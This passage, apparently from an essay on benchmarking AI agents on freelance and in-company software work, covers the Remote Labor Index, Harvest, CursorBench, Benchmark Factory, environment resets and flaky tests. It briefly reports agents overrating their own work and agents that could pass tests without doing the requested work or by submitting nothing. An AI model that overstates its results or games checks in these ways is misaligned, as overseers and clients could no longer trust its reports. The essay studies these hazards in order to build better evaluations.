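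An automation rate of 20% would not mean that AI could do 20% of the jobs on Upwork, because Mazeika and colleagues left out some kinds of work. They excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and this exclusion makes the score lower than it would be for freelance work in general. They also excluded work that depends on talking to the client, which probably raises the score. They instruct the agent not to ask questions, whereas a freelancer with a vague brief would normally ask the client to clarify it.

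### From 2.5% to 41.3%

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. Across all the agents, Mazeika and colleagues found that 46% of the deliverables were of poor quality and 36% had parts missing. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mainly in audio work (such as separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment), image generation, writing and data retrieval.

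By July 2026, the newsletter Import AI (2026) was reporting a best score of 16.1%, from Anthropic's Fable 5, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave the same figure. This early figure may have covered only part of the set, since 38 successes out of 240 would be 15.8% and 39 would be 16.3%.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 35 of 218 projects, or 16.1%, and another 22 have no result yet. If the agent fails all 22, its rate on the whole set is 35 ÷ 240, or 14.6%. If it completes all of them, the rate is 57 ÷ 240, or 23.8%. The 16.1% figure is a good estimate for the whole set only if the missing projects are about as hard as the rest, which is unlikely if, say, they are missing because the agent ran out of time. In this example the agent would still rank first, because even 14.6% is well above the 8.3% achieved by Opus 4.8, the next-best model.

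The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives Fable 5's success rate as 15.8%, which is 38 projects if the rate covers all 240.

The score has since risen a great deal. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, reports the figures Anthropic published in November with its new model, Fable 5.2. The model scored 41.3%, about twice the rate of its nearest competitors. The table combines these figures with earlier ones from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects, assuming the rate covers the full set.

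| Results published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Opus 5.5 | about 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

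Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals for these rates. If the 240 projects are treated as a random sample, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way for Fable 5 and six for Fable 5.2. The gap between those two is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are only one project apart, so they are effectively tied.

The rise reflects better working conditions for the agents as well as better models. In 2025, each attempt could cost at most $30, and sessions in which the agent operated a desktop computer ended after an hour by default. For the July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project and provided more than 30 professional programs, plus a powerful graphics chip for tasks that needed one. It also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work, because agents tended to overrate their own work. Manus might have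 completed more than six projects under these conditions. The July models are easier to compare with one another, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, to allow for its higher prices, while the other two had $50.

### Longer projects are not harder for AI

METR, the outside evaluator that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, often describes a model by its time horizon, which is how long a person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI cites METR's estimate of about an hour and a half for o3. The method assumes that agents succeed less often as tasks get longer.

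To test this assumption, the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long they had taken the professionals. The agents' success rates were flat or slightly higher on longer projects. The Center concluded that a time horizon describes these results poorly, though it accepts that the method works in narrower fields such as coding.

Whether an agent can do a job seems to depend more on the kind of work than on how long it would take a person. A skilled musician can transcribe a piece of music fairly quickly, but current agents can't do it. Yet an agent may take only a few minutes to produce an illustration or a program that would take a person many hours.

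Adding work to a given job could still make it harder. Suppose an agent completes 40% of short coding projects and 20% of long ones, and 5% of short music projects and none of the long ones. If the short projects are 80% music and 20% coding, and the long ones are 20% music and 80% coding, the agent completes 12% of the short projects and 16% of the long ones. Its overall success rate is higher on long projects, even though they are harder in both fields. To rule this out, the Center would have to compare short and long projects within each category, but in July it had only 38 successes across 23 categories, too few to do that well. Fable 5.2's 99 successes would help somewhat.

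Freelancers charge more for jobs that take longer, so a price partly measures human hours. If the finding holds and those hours don't predict whether an agent will succeed, an agent may complete a $2,000 project easily and fail at a $50 one.

### Whether a price measures economic value

Like SWE-Lancer, the Remote Labor Index reports dollars earned, and its first results show the same mismatch between projects completed and money earned. GPT-5 completed four projects and earned $1,180, while Grok 4 completed five and earned $858. Mazeika and colleagues also list $858 for a different set-up of GPT-5 that completed only two projects, so one of these figures may be an error. Manus, the leader, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money.

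These totals are not a reliable measure of the economic value of what the agents can do. Prices partly reflect difficulty, and Expensify presumably had good reasons to pay more for a large feature than for a small fix. But a client whose website has just gone down will pay more than one who can wait a month. Freelancers who live somewhere cheap can accept less, and newcomers often undercharge to get their first reviews. SWE-Lancer's prices also come from one client. If Expensify offers $250 for every small bug, that price reflects the company's policy much more than the individual bug.

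Even a carefully negotiated price falls somewhere between the least the freelancer would accept and the most the client would pay, so it doesn't measure what the work is worth to the client. If the wrong total in the expenses app is driving away customers who would have paid $20,000, a $250 repair is worth far more than $250. Work can also be worth less than its price, as when a client pays $600 for a logo and never uses it.

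Despite these objections, the price is useful because it was set outside the evaluation. A client and a freelancer agreed on it for their own reasons, usually before anyone thought of giving the job to an AI. An evaluator who made up difficulty scores could, even unintentionally, give more weight to tasks that suit a favoured model.

Counting every task equally isn't neutral either, because the accuracy score then depends on how the evaluator divides up the work. Splitting a $1,000 feature into four tasks quadruples its weight in that score but leaves the dollar total unchanged.

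This reply is more persuasive for SWE-Lancer than for the Remote Labor Index, where workers reported the prices, sometimes years later, and Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust them for inflation. In both cases, the evaluators still decided which jobs to include. The reply justifies using prices as weights but not treating the total as income, since nobody paid o3 $86,100. If any client could get the same repairs from an agent for a few dollars, the price of those repairs would fall.

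OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting as AI use grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. Prices from a few years ago will therefore become a worse guide to what clients would pay.

### The cost of trying an agent

Dollars earned also leaves out what the client would spend on the agent. In the original tests, the average AI deliverable cost $2.34 to produce, a negligible amount for a $200 project. By July 2026, the spending limit for Fable 5 was $150. An agent that works for hours and has a second agent checking it is no longer almost free, even though prices for a given level of ability tend to fall. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, announced a lower price per word of output than for the previous version.

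Mazeika and colleagues have another measure that does include the agent's cost. They call it autoflation, and it is the percentage by which the cost of the whole set of projects would fall if the client used the cheapest successful method for each one:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) ÷ Σ H

H is the professional's price for a project, and A is the cost of the cheapest agent that finished it. If no agent finished it, A is infinite and the client pays H. When an agent finishes a $200 project for $5, the client saves $195.

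The formula counts the saving as zero when the agent fails. In practice the client would lose money, because they would pay for the agent's attempt and spend time checking the result before hiring a person. The formula therefore assumes that the client knows in advance which projects the agent can do.

A client who doesn't know this, and who tries the agent before hiring anyone, faces a different calculation. Let p be the agent's chance of success, a the cost of an attempt and c the cost of checking it. The expected cost of trying the agent first is a + c + (1 − p)H, compared with H for going straight to the freelancer. Trying the agent saves money only if:

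a + c < p × H

For a $200 project and Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, the right-hand side is $31.60. In 2025, the evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a piece of work, but the faults were often obvious and they had the professional's version to compare it with. At $60 an hour, that is $11.40, which leaves about $20 for the agent. With Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3%, the client could spend about $71 on the agent. Most clients should do better by giving the agent only the kinds of work it is good at. But checking will probably take longer as agents improve, because their mistakes will be harder to spot.

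## Using tickets and developer requests recorded inside companies

Most programmers work for a salary on private code, so their individual tasks have no price or public record. Their employers do have records, though. The request may be in an issue tracker or a coding assistant's log, and the resulting change is in the repository. To use this work, an evaluator first has to match each request to the right change.

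Matching tickets to code changes can be awkward, because one ticket may lead to several changes and one change may close several tickets. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) kept only bugs with a single patch, and patches that fixed a single bug. They also removed bugs whose tests depended on a "magic constant", a name or value that nobody could work out from the ticket. After also filtering out bugs with screenshots, long patches or flaky tests, they had 178 bugs from Google's tracker.

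People had reported 78 of these bugs, and automatic checking tools had reported the other 100. An agent running Gemini 1.5 Pro made 20 attempts at each bug. At least one attempt passed the tests for 73% of the machine-reported bugs and 25.6% of the human-reported ones. An automatic tool typically lists the commands that reproduce the failure, whereas a colleague may describe only what looked wrong. The overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of tickets.

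Many developers now also type requests to a coding assistant, which gives a company a second record of requests, in the words the agent receives.

### From a conversation to a task at Meta

Meta's Harvest test set comes from this second kind of record. REAP, the pipeline Jha and colleagues built to produce it, starts with a log that links a conversation to a merged diff whenever the developer accepted code from Meta's assistant and some of that code survives in the diff. They drop any diff that drew on more than one conversation, since no single request would describe it. They also use only single-turn conversations, in which the developer sent one message and the assistant changed the code without further guidance.

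A developer might type "search still returns deleted groups, filter them out like we do for pages". A classifier (Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a set of instructions) reads this message without seeing the diff and assigns it to one of 17 types of request. It would probably choose "bug fix", which counts as testable. Requests to explain how search works, write documentation or adjust the look of a page would count as untestable. Other filters remove template messages, such as a standard instruction to summarise a conversation, and prompts that identify the solution.

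Next, Meta's build system supplies tests that are statistically likely to be affected by the changed files. For the search bug, it might return a test of group search, a test of a page that calls group search, and a test of group advertising that only has a similar name. A second AI agent reads the diff and the source of each test. It discards the third test and keeps the first two, because they run the changed code directly or through something that depends on it. REAP then reverses the change in the current codebase and runs the remaining tests several times to confirm that they fail without the change.

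Jha and colleagues originally ran the tests before checking their relevance. In a system as large as Meta's, a test may fail because a machine ran out of memory and then pass on the next run, which makes it look like a fail-to-pass test. An agent could later pass such a test by submitting nothing. Checking relevance first left enough time to run the remaining tests repeatedly, and the number of usable tasks rose from 108 to 132.

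### How often the filters are wrong

Two of the researchers checked 100 prompts, half of which the classifier had accepted, and measured its accuracy at 87%. It had wrongly accepted three prompts and wrongly rejected ten. Five of those ten were requests such as "Can you add some logs", which it misclassified as investigations rather than code changes. The two researchers also checked 50 pairs of diffs and tests and agreed with the relevance agent on 43, an accuracy of 86%.

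Jha and colleagues compare these figures with how often the two researchers agreed before discussing a case, which was 85% for prompts and 70% for tests. They conclude that the prompt classifier is about as reliable as a person and that the relevance agent may be more consistent than a person. This comparison favors the AI, because when two researchers disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them still matches the verdict they eventually settle on. Assuming they kept the answers they had already agreed on, the researchers matched the final verdict on average for 92.5% of prompts and 85% of tests. By that measure, the classifier was somewhat worse than a person at judging prompts, and the agent was about as good as a person at judging tests.

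Wrong rejections make the test set smaller and possibly less typical. Ten of the 50 rejected prompts were testable. If the classifier rejects four prompts for every one it accepts, out of 100 prompts it accepts about 19 testable ones and wrongly rejects 16. The relevance filter also removed some kinds of work more often than others. It kept only about 60% of tasks that involved removing unused code, because deleting such code rarely makes a failing test pass.

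### What Harvest measures

The 132 tasks are mostly in Hack, a programming language that Meta developed for its own use. The median reference solution changes 39 lines in two files, and the median task has a single fail-to-pass test. In many of the prompts, developers ask the agent to copy an existing pattern. One developer complains that a search filter is broken and points to another file where it works.

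Five models attempted every task three times and solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about one percentage point, a difference of only one or two tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind. Meta also compared harnesses and found that giving the agent developers' notes about the codebase raised a basic harness's score by 6.4 points but did not help a harness with about three times as many tools. A company can use a result like this immediately and could not have got it from a public benchmark.

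The pipeline filtered tens of thousands of diffs, so the ones that remain are an unusual sample. Jha and colleagues say that their scores probably reflect performance on cleaner and better-specified requests than Meta's developers generally make. They left out visual changes, documentation, debugging over several messages, and any conversation that did not end in a merged change. They also warn that an agent could pass the tests without doing everything the developer wanted.

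Because Harvest includes only single-turn requests, every task is one for which an earlier assistant produced usable code from one message, although the developer may have edited that code before merging. The benchmark therefore largely excludes jobs the assistant could not do this way, and its reference solutions were partly written by an AI. The best model still failed more than 40% of the tasks, which is somewhat surprising. One possible reason is that the original assistant could see the developer's unsaved or uncommitted work, which REAP does not yet restore. Another is that developers may have fixed the assistant's mistakes by hand.

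The restriction also excludes a lot of ordinary use. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) examined 4,782 sessions with the agent in JetBrains' programming tools. Of these, 50.9% contained a single message from the user, and a third contained three or more.

### CursorBench and its current scores

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, also starts from its own engineers' sessions. A tool called Cursor Blame traces committed code back to the request that produced it (Jain, *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, 2026). The request becomes the prompt, and the committed code becomes the reference solution. Many of the tasks use Cursor's internal code, so models are less likely to have seen them in training.

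Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median prompt length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks it examined. The median reference solution changes 181 lines, compared with seven to ten in two versions of SWE-bench. In one task, a developer complains that a program reported failure after three attempts, even though the second and third had succeeded. The developer points to some lines of code and server logs and asks the agent to fix the problem. The code looks correct, and the logs contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a fault in a build tool, which rewrites the code so that an error from the first attempt carries over into the later ones. Requests this vague often have several good answers, so Cursor uses AI agents as graders.

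Cursor updates the tasks every few months as its engineers ask agents to do more. Version 3.0 consisted of edits, refactoring and bug fixes. Later versions added planning, code review and long investigations. On 1 December 2026, Cursor's leaderboard for version 4.1 included these results:

| Model and effort setting | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 65.4% | $10.67 |
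| Fable 5.2, max | 61.3% | $48.11 |
| Opus 5.5, max | 58.1% | $11.88 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, medium | 57.7% | $3.07 |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 48.6% | $10.19 |
| Haiku 5.5, max | 48.4% | $1.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 40.9% | $7.60 |

The leaderboard listed no GPT-6 models. Its scores alone don't show how much the models differ in price. Gemini 4 Neon at medium effort came within four points of Fable 5.2 for about a sixteenth of the cost.

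Frequent updates keep the tasks current but make it hard to follow progress over time. Between versions 4.0 and 4.1, Cursor changed only the instruction-following problems and the time limit. Even so, Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort fell from 39.2% to 34.3%, while Gemini 4 Argon at high effort rose from 52.9% to 56.5%. Some of this may be chance, and Cursor warns against reading much into small differences.

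Cursor also sells the product it tunes with CursorBench, and it trains its own models. In March 2026 it reported that its Composer 2 model scored 61.3% on version 3, behind GPT-5.4 but ahead of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Composer 2 scored below all three in Cursor's own harness. One innocent explanation is that Cursor trained Composer 2 in an imitation of its product, on the kinds of user requests that CursorBench tests. But Cursor also tracked CursorBench scores during training, and a company that repeatedly picks whichever version of a model does better on a test will gradually fit the model to the test, even if it never trains on the tasks.

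Cursor's own models do not always rank high on its leaderboard. In the November table for version 4.0, Composer 2.5 scored 27.7% and ranked 73rd of 81 entries. But outsiders cannot rerun the test, and the CursorBench results that Epoch AI publishes are copied from Cursor's leaderboard. Jain reports that the rankings match users' experience better than public benchmarks do, but the evidence for this also comes from Cursor's own measurements.

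### Letting an agent build the benchmark

Harvest requires a suitable test for every change, and many teams have no record of such tests. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, a different group at Meta, describe a system that can work without them. An AI agent writes a database query to select merged changes and turns each one into a task, with the change's title and summary as the prompt. For the five groups of teams in the study, GPT-5.5 compared each attempt with the merged change and scored it out of 100. An attempt passed if its score reached a threshold, which was between 60 and 80 in the accepted benchmarks.

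Nobody inspects every task. Instead, the benchmark has to reproduce a ranking of models that Shahidi and colleagues believe they already know. For four of the five groups, they sorted four Claude models into three tiers: Opus 4.7 alone at the top, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 together below it, and Opus 4.5 last. If r is a model's pass rate, then for every model *a* in a higher tier than model *b*:

r_a − r_b ≥ 0.05

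All pass rates must also lie between 10% and 85%, so that the tasks are neither too hard nor too easy. When a candidate benchmark fails, the agent looks for the cause and tries a repair. It first considers selecting different changes and moves the threshold only as a last resort. It may not alter the grader or the expected ranking to make the benchmark pass. After five failed rounds, it hands the candidate to a person. A person also reviews every benchmark the agent accepts.

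Shahidi and colleagues tested whether the rule catches bad benchmarks by building some. One consisted entirely of changes of at most five lines, and every model passed more than 90% of it, which broke both conditions. Another used a grader with the wrong reference solutions, which gave every attempt zero. They also shuffled the models' results so that no true ranking remained, and found that five fresh samples of tasks would produce an acceptable ranking by chance at most 1.4% of the time.

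The accepted benchmarks also ranked systems that had not been used to build them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of new tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low effort. This matters because an agent that keeps repairing a benchmark until four models rank in the expected order could have fitted it to their quirks.

A correct ranking is still weak evidence that the grading is sound. One of the deliberately broken graders read only the agent's account of its work, not the code, yet it put all the models in the expected order. Perhaps models that program better also write more convincing reports. This grader failed only the 85% ceiling, because it passed at least 90% of every model's attempts. It would have met both conditions if the threshold had been exactly 94 marks.

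### When the expected ranking is wrong

The rule can also reject a good benchmark by chance. If two models truly differ by eight percentage points and give different results on 30% of tasks, their measured gap on a sample of 96 tasks would fall short of five points more than a quarter of the time. The rule requires five such pairs of models to pass at once. When Shahidi and colleagues reran one benchmark with 52 new tasks and its normal grader, only three of the five pairs met the margin.

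More worryingly, the expected ranking may be wrong for a particular team. A model that is weaker in general might be better at an unusual language or at the small, repetitive changes that make up most of the team's work. The team would need to know this, but the agent would treat the result as a fault and look for other tasks.

Something close to this happened with the second group of teams. At first, Opus 4.7 passed 70% of their tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%. The agent then rewrote its query to select larger changes, of three to six files and at least 50 lines, which replaced 81 of the 96 tasks. The scores became 67% and 59%, and the benchmark was then acceptable. The new tasks separate the models better, but the first result suggested that the two models were about equally good on the original mixture of changes, which might have been more useful to a team choosing between them.

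For another group, the bottom-tier model beat a middle-tier model in two successive rounds, and Shahidi and colleagues rejected the benchmark. They later built a new benchmark from a wider set of projects, but by then they had dropped the bottom-tier model, so they never found out whether the surprising result was real.

They recognise this risk and partly guard against it. The agent may remove an individual task only if it is defective, and outside evidence can change the expected ranking. When Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as Opus 4.6 in the first group, under three graders and a check that ran the code, they put the two models in the same tier. Outside evidence helps only if somebody looks for it. Publishing the scores on the first, unrepaired sample alongside the final ones would be a sensible precaution.

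The rule is most useful to a company that needs a test sensitive enough to tell two versions of an agent apart. It is a poor way to find out whether the usual ranking of models holds on the company's own code, because it assumes that the ranking holds. It would better suit the task in *EvalBuilder* (2026), where agents build a small benchmark to reproduce the known results of a larger one.

### Verbatim or rewritten requests

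Another weakness of Benchmark Factory's prompts is that they can omit details of the merged change, because programmers write a change's title and summary for reviewers, who can read the diff. Three engineers at Meta checked 58 of the grader's verdicts and found five that were wrong. In all five, the grader had failed an agent for leaving out details that were in the merged change but not in the prompt.

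Verbatim requests can have the same gap, since developers often add requirements as the work goes on. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, built tasks from whole conversations with coding agents and found that 87.6% of the tasks depended on something the developer said after the first message. For jobs that spanned several sessions, AI-written task descriptions covered 26% of the requirements when based on the first message and 75% when based on the full record. An agent given only the first message of such a job would fail because it lacked many of the requirements.

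Lu and colleagues therefore rewrite the conversation as a single list of requirements, each with a reference to the messages that support it, and leave out anything the developer later withdrew. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, do much the same with 43 tasks from Alibaba. To check the method, Lu and colleagues asked four engineers to review tasks from the engineers' own code. The engineers accepted the description in all 52 reviews that got as far as judging it. The tasks were still hard. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 15.5% to 20.8% of this company's 56 tasks, depending on the harness.

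The drawback of rewriting requests is that it removes part of the agent's job. A large part of a coding assistant's job is working out what a short request means. The first messages in JetBrains' sessions average 31 words, while the descriptions in Lu and colleagues' public test set average 374.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this difference by giving seven models the same 381 tasks with two kinds of prompt. One was the original public issue, and the other was a shorter, more casual version that contained only the kinds of information real users tend to provide. The models' success rate was 6.4 percentage points lower with the shorter prompts. For bug fixes, stating what the program should do instead raised the success rate by about eight points, whereas instructions for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference. Some of the overall drop may reflect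 the hidden tests rather than how well models interpret vague requests, because the tests stayed the same and some may have checked details that the shorter prompt left out.

*ARE-bench* (2026) keeps more of the original conversation. It cuts a long session at a later request, restores the files to that point, and gives the agent the request together with the earlier instructions that still apply. Slinko and colleagues instead split existing issues into three successive messages. This roughly doubled the cost of running the agents but had no consistent effect on how many of the 700 tasks they solved.

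Verbatim prompts work best when one message was enough, as in Harvest, and the tests check only what a competent colleague could infer from it. For longer jobs, a rewritten prompt is usually fairer, but the score then measures how well the agent follows a specification more than how well it understands a developer.

### Requests from people who already use an assistant

Harvest and CursorBench contain only jobs that someone chose to give to an AI. Developers learn what an assistant is good at and tend to do the rest themselves, so the hardest work may never be logged. Both test sets also require committed code, which excludes many of the requests that went badly.

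This selection can hide progress as well as exaggerate ability. A company might have 500 easy jobs and 500 hard ones, and its developers might give the assistant 400 of the easy jobs and 50 of the hard ones. An agent that can do 70% of the easy jobs and 10% of the hard ones would then solve 63% of the logged requests but only 40% of all the work. If a new model doubled the success rate on hard jobs to 20%, the score on logged requests would rise by one point, to 64%, while the share of all the work the agent could do would rise by five, to 45%. If the company looked only at the score on logged requests, it might decide that the new model is not worth buying.

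Regular updates correct this only slowly, because developers have to discover that the new model can do harder jobs before they start requesting them. Tickets are a better source for this purpose because they exist whether or not anyone thought of giving them to an AI. The people who filed Google's 78 human-reported bugs, for example, were not choosing tasks for one. A company could take a random sample of recent tickets, record how many it has to discard because they lack a usable test, and report the results separately from those on assistant requests.

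Users of one assistant are also a poor guide to users of another. Slinko and colleagues compared the long sessions from JetBrains with three public collections and found a different mixture of requests in each. In JetBrains' sessions, bug fixes and new features together made up less than half of the messages, and much of the rest consisted of questions, plans, reviews and commands to run. CursorBench's sessions come from a particularly unusual group of users, engineers who build a coding agent for a living. They probably know better than most developers what to ask for and how little they need to explain.

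## Rebuilding the work environment and resetting it between runs

Once an evaluator has matched a request to the right code change, they need to rebuild the environment where the agent will work. This is fairly simple for the username bug in Django. The evaluator downloads the repository, switches to the commit (a saved version of the code) just before the fix, installs a suitable version of Python and runs the tests. Nearly everything the original programmer used is in the repository or can still be downloaded. Rebuilding is harder in a large company, where much of what a programmer uses is not in the repository and can't be downloaded.

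### Why an old commit is not an old workplace

Suppose a developer asked Meta's assistant in January to remove deleted groups from the search results, and in December an evaluator wants to turn that request into a task. The January code is easy to retrieve because the repository keeps every version. But the company's code search covers only the current code. When the agent searches for the code that already filters out deleted pages, the top result is a file created in June, which isn't in the agent's copy. The agent then tries to build the program, but the January compiler has expired.

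Jha and colleagues call this the "time travel" problem. In a large monorepo, code search and navigation services continuously index the latest version and cannot return to an older one. Command-line tools and compilers expire automatically, for example after 30 to 365 days. Build systems and type checkers often depend on precomputed indices of the whole repository, which expire within days to weeks. Regenerating these indices for old code may fail because current tools are incompatible with it. Companies usually keep the logs of automatic test runs only briefly, so the error message that prompted a request may be gone. Some companies also forbid running outdated code near live services.

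A search index from the wrong month can damage the results more than an expired compiler. The expired compiler stops the task, so the evaluator notices. With the wrong index, the task still runs, but the agent wastes time on files that don't exist in its copy, and its failure looks like a lack of ability.

### Freezing everything in a container

For a small project, evaluators usually save the operating system, tools, packages and code together as an image. They start each run in a fresh container made from that image and delete the container afterwards.

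The evaluator can save a separate image for each task or one image for all of them. Inspect Evals gives approximate times for both methods with SWE-Lancer, measured on an Apple computer. A separate image takes about 40 seconds to download and another 40 to start, because the app is already compiled. The shared image is downloaded only once but takes about 200 seconds to start each time, because it must switch to the right version of the code, install packages and compile the app. For four rollouts on each of 195 coding tasks, startup would take about 43 hours of machine time with the shared image and 11 with separate ones, including downloads. Separate images use more storage, but fewer steps can fail at the start of a run.

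Deleting the container doesn't always reset everything. Inspect Evals warns that some of SWE-Lancer's test processes may not shut down completely, so memory use can build up over a run. A solution that would have passed at the beginning of the run might then fail near the end for lack of memory. Evaluators can reduce this risk by restarting the machine periodically and running the tasks in a different order each time.

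The date can also break a test, because a container normally takes its clock from the machine it runs on. Suppose a test creates a free trial that ends on 31 December 2026 and checks that it is still active. The test will fail after that date even if the image hasn't changed, so the evaluator has to freeze the clock as well.

Freezing the environment is much harder in a monorepo. The search service, its index and the build system run on many machines outside the repository, so a complete image would have to include much of the company's infrastructure.

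### Reverting the change on today's code

REAP, Meta's pipeline, avoids the problem by taking the current codebase and reverting only the change that solved the task. Today's compiler works because nearly all the code is current, and the search index differs from the agent's copy by a few dozen lines instead of eleven months of work. Those lines are the answer, which creates the separate problem of hiding them from the agent. The method also makes the reference solution easy to check, because reapplying it restores the current code.

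But the method works for fewer old changes as later edits rewrite the same code. Suppose the January fix added a condition to one line of the search function. If nobody has touched that line since, the evaluator can take the condition out. If somebody rewrote the function in June, the original line no longer exists, and the version-control software reports a conflict. A person might be able to work out how the new function would look without the fix, but that would create a bug that nobody had encountered. Jha and colleagues exclude such changes.

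Other programmers keep editing the code, so conflicts accumulate. If 5% of the remaining changes became impossible to revert each month, Harvest's 132 tasks would shrink to about 71 within a year. The remaining tasks would also be less typical. A large change has more lines that somebody might later edit, so an ageing test set probably drifts towards small changes in rarely edited parts of the codebase. Harvest's changes have a mean size of 698 lines, far above the median, and the largest is 77,879 lines.

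Reversing an old change in the current code, even without conflicts, produces a codebase that never existed. Code written later may call a function that the change introduced, in which case the program no longer builds. A programmer may also have later copied the fix into a neighbouring feature, giving the agent an example that the original developer didn't have.

### Simulated services and fresh tasks

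When a task depends on a live service, the evaluator can replace the service with an imitation. The simplest kind stores the real service's replies and plays them back. This works for a weather forecast or a currency rate, but not for a service whose replies depend on what the agent has already done. If the agent adds an expense to a simulated accounting system, the expense should appear the next time the agent requests the list. Imitating more of this behaviour means writing and maintaining more software, and an agent that takes a reasonable route nobody anticipated will get an error message. In March 2026, Jain listed reproducing tasks that use external services among the problems Cursor still had to solve before it could test agents that work for long periods on their own computers.

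The last remedy is to accept that tasks expire and build new ones regularly. Meta does this with Harvest, and REAP is automatic mainly because tasks have to be replaced regularly. For SWE-bench Verified, 90 engineers screened the tasks by hand, which a company could hardly repeat for every new version.

Scores from different versions are then hard to compare, as with CursorBench. If an older model is still available, running it on the new tasks would show whether they have become easier. An evaluator can also keep a small set of tasks unchanged, chosen because they depend least on outside services, though these will be unusually simple.

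### Flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the code being tested. The machine may run out of memory, a download may take too long, or two parts of the test may finish in an unexpected order.

Flaky tests can raise or lower a score, depending on when they fail. Meta found that a test that fails by chance while the evaluator is building the task can be mislabeled as fail-to-pass, and an empty solution later passes it. If a test fails by chance during grading, a correct solution is marked wrong.

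REAP mainly guards against the first error. It considers only tests that passed when last run on the current code and that Meta hasn't labelled as flaky. It then runs each relevant test three times on the code without the change. The first two runs are a warm-up, because early runs in Meta's system often fail while the machine is preparing an isolated test environment. A test qualifies only if the third run fails. REAP also searches the log of the third run for signs of a temporary fault, such as a timeout, and drops the test if it finds one.

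As Jha and colleagues describe the check, only the third run counts. A stricter rule would require the test to fail in all three. A genuine fail-to-pass test should fail every time on the old code, so a single pass suggests that the test doesn't need the change. The stricter rule would catch more flaky tests, lose few genuine ones, and require no extra runs.

Neither version detects a test that occasionally fails on correct code, because all three runs use the code without the change. Such failures add up quickly when a solution has to pass every test. If each of *n* tests fails by chance with probability *q*, and the failures are independent, a correct solution passes them all with probability:

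(1 − q)ⁿ

If ten tests each fail a correct solution 2% of the time, independently of one another, the solution passes all ten with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A model that correctly solved 60% of such tasks would score only 49%. A correct solution would pass 94% of the time with three tests per task, the median in Harvest, and 36% of the time with 51. The loss is smaller if the tests tend to fail together, for instance because they share an overloaded machine. If all ten always failed at the same moments, a correct solution would still pass 98% of the time.

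Rerunning a failed test, and accepting a pass on the second try, nearly eliminates false failures from flaky tests. Each test would then wrongly fail only 0.04% of the time, and a correct solution would pass all ten tests in 99.6% of cases. But this is too generous to an agent whose own code works only some of the time. A program that fails a test on half of its runs would pass that test 75% of the time. It is fairer to repair or remove flaky tests before the evaluation, and to allow second tries only for faults that clearly come from the machine.

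Agents vary between runs too, so a changing score doesn't prove that the tests are flaky. In Harvest, most tasks gave the same result in all three of a model's runs, but some did not. To find the cause, an evaluator can save the agent's finished code and run the tests on it again. If the result changes, the tests, the machine or the agent's code must be behaving inconsistently. If it stays the same, the agent probably wrote different solutions on different attempts.

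### SWE-Lancer without an internet connection

SWE-Lancer originally needed an internet connection, which caused this kind of problem on a larger scale because a correct repair could fail if an outside service was slow or had changed. Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025) announced an offline version, dated 17 July 2025, in *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*.

The update also fixed several other faults that had affected earnings. OpenAI then revised every SWE-Lancer result in its system card for o3 and o4-mini, including the earnings of the two versions of o3. The card now contains only the revised figures, so readers can't tell how much the connection had affected the results compared with the other faults. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's earnings come from the original February study, which predates the update, and this is another reason not to compare them with o3's.

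The update made the app and its tests independent of the internet, which removes one cause of variation. But one of the two o3 versions could still browse the web, and what an agent finds there can change from one day to the next.

### Actions that a reset cannot undo

Deleting a container restores its files, but it does not take back an email the agent sent or restore a record it changed in someone else's database. Even routine coding requests can have such effects, since some of Harvest's prompts ask the agent to create a diff and assign reviewers. If an evaluator ran one of these prompts three times on each of five models with live tools, the reviewers would get 15 requests to look at the same change.

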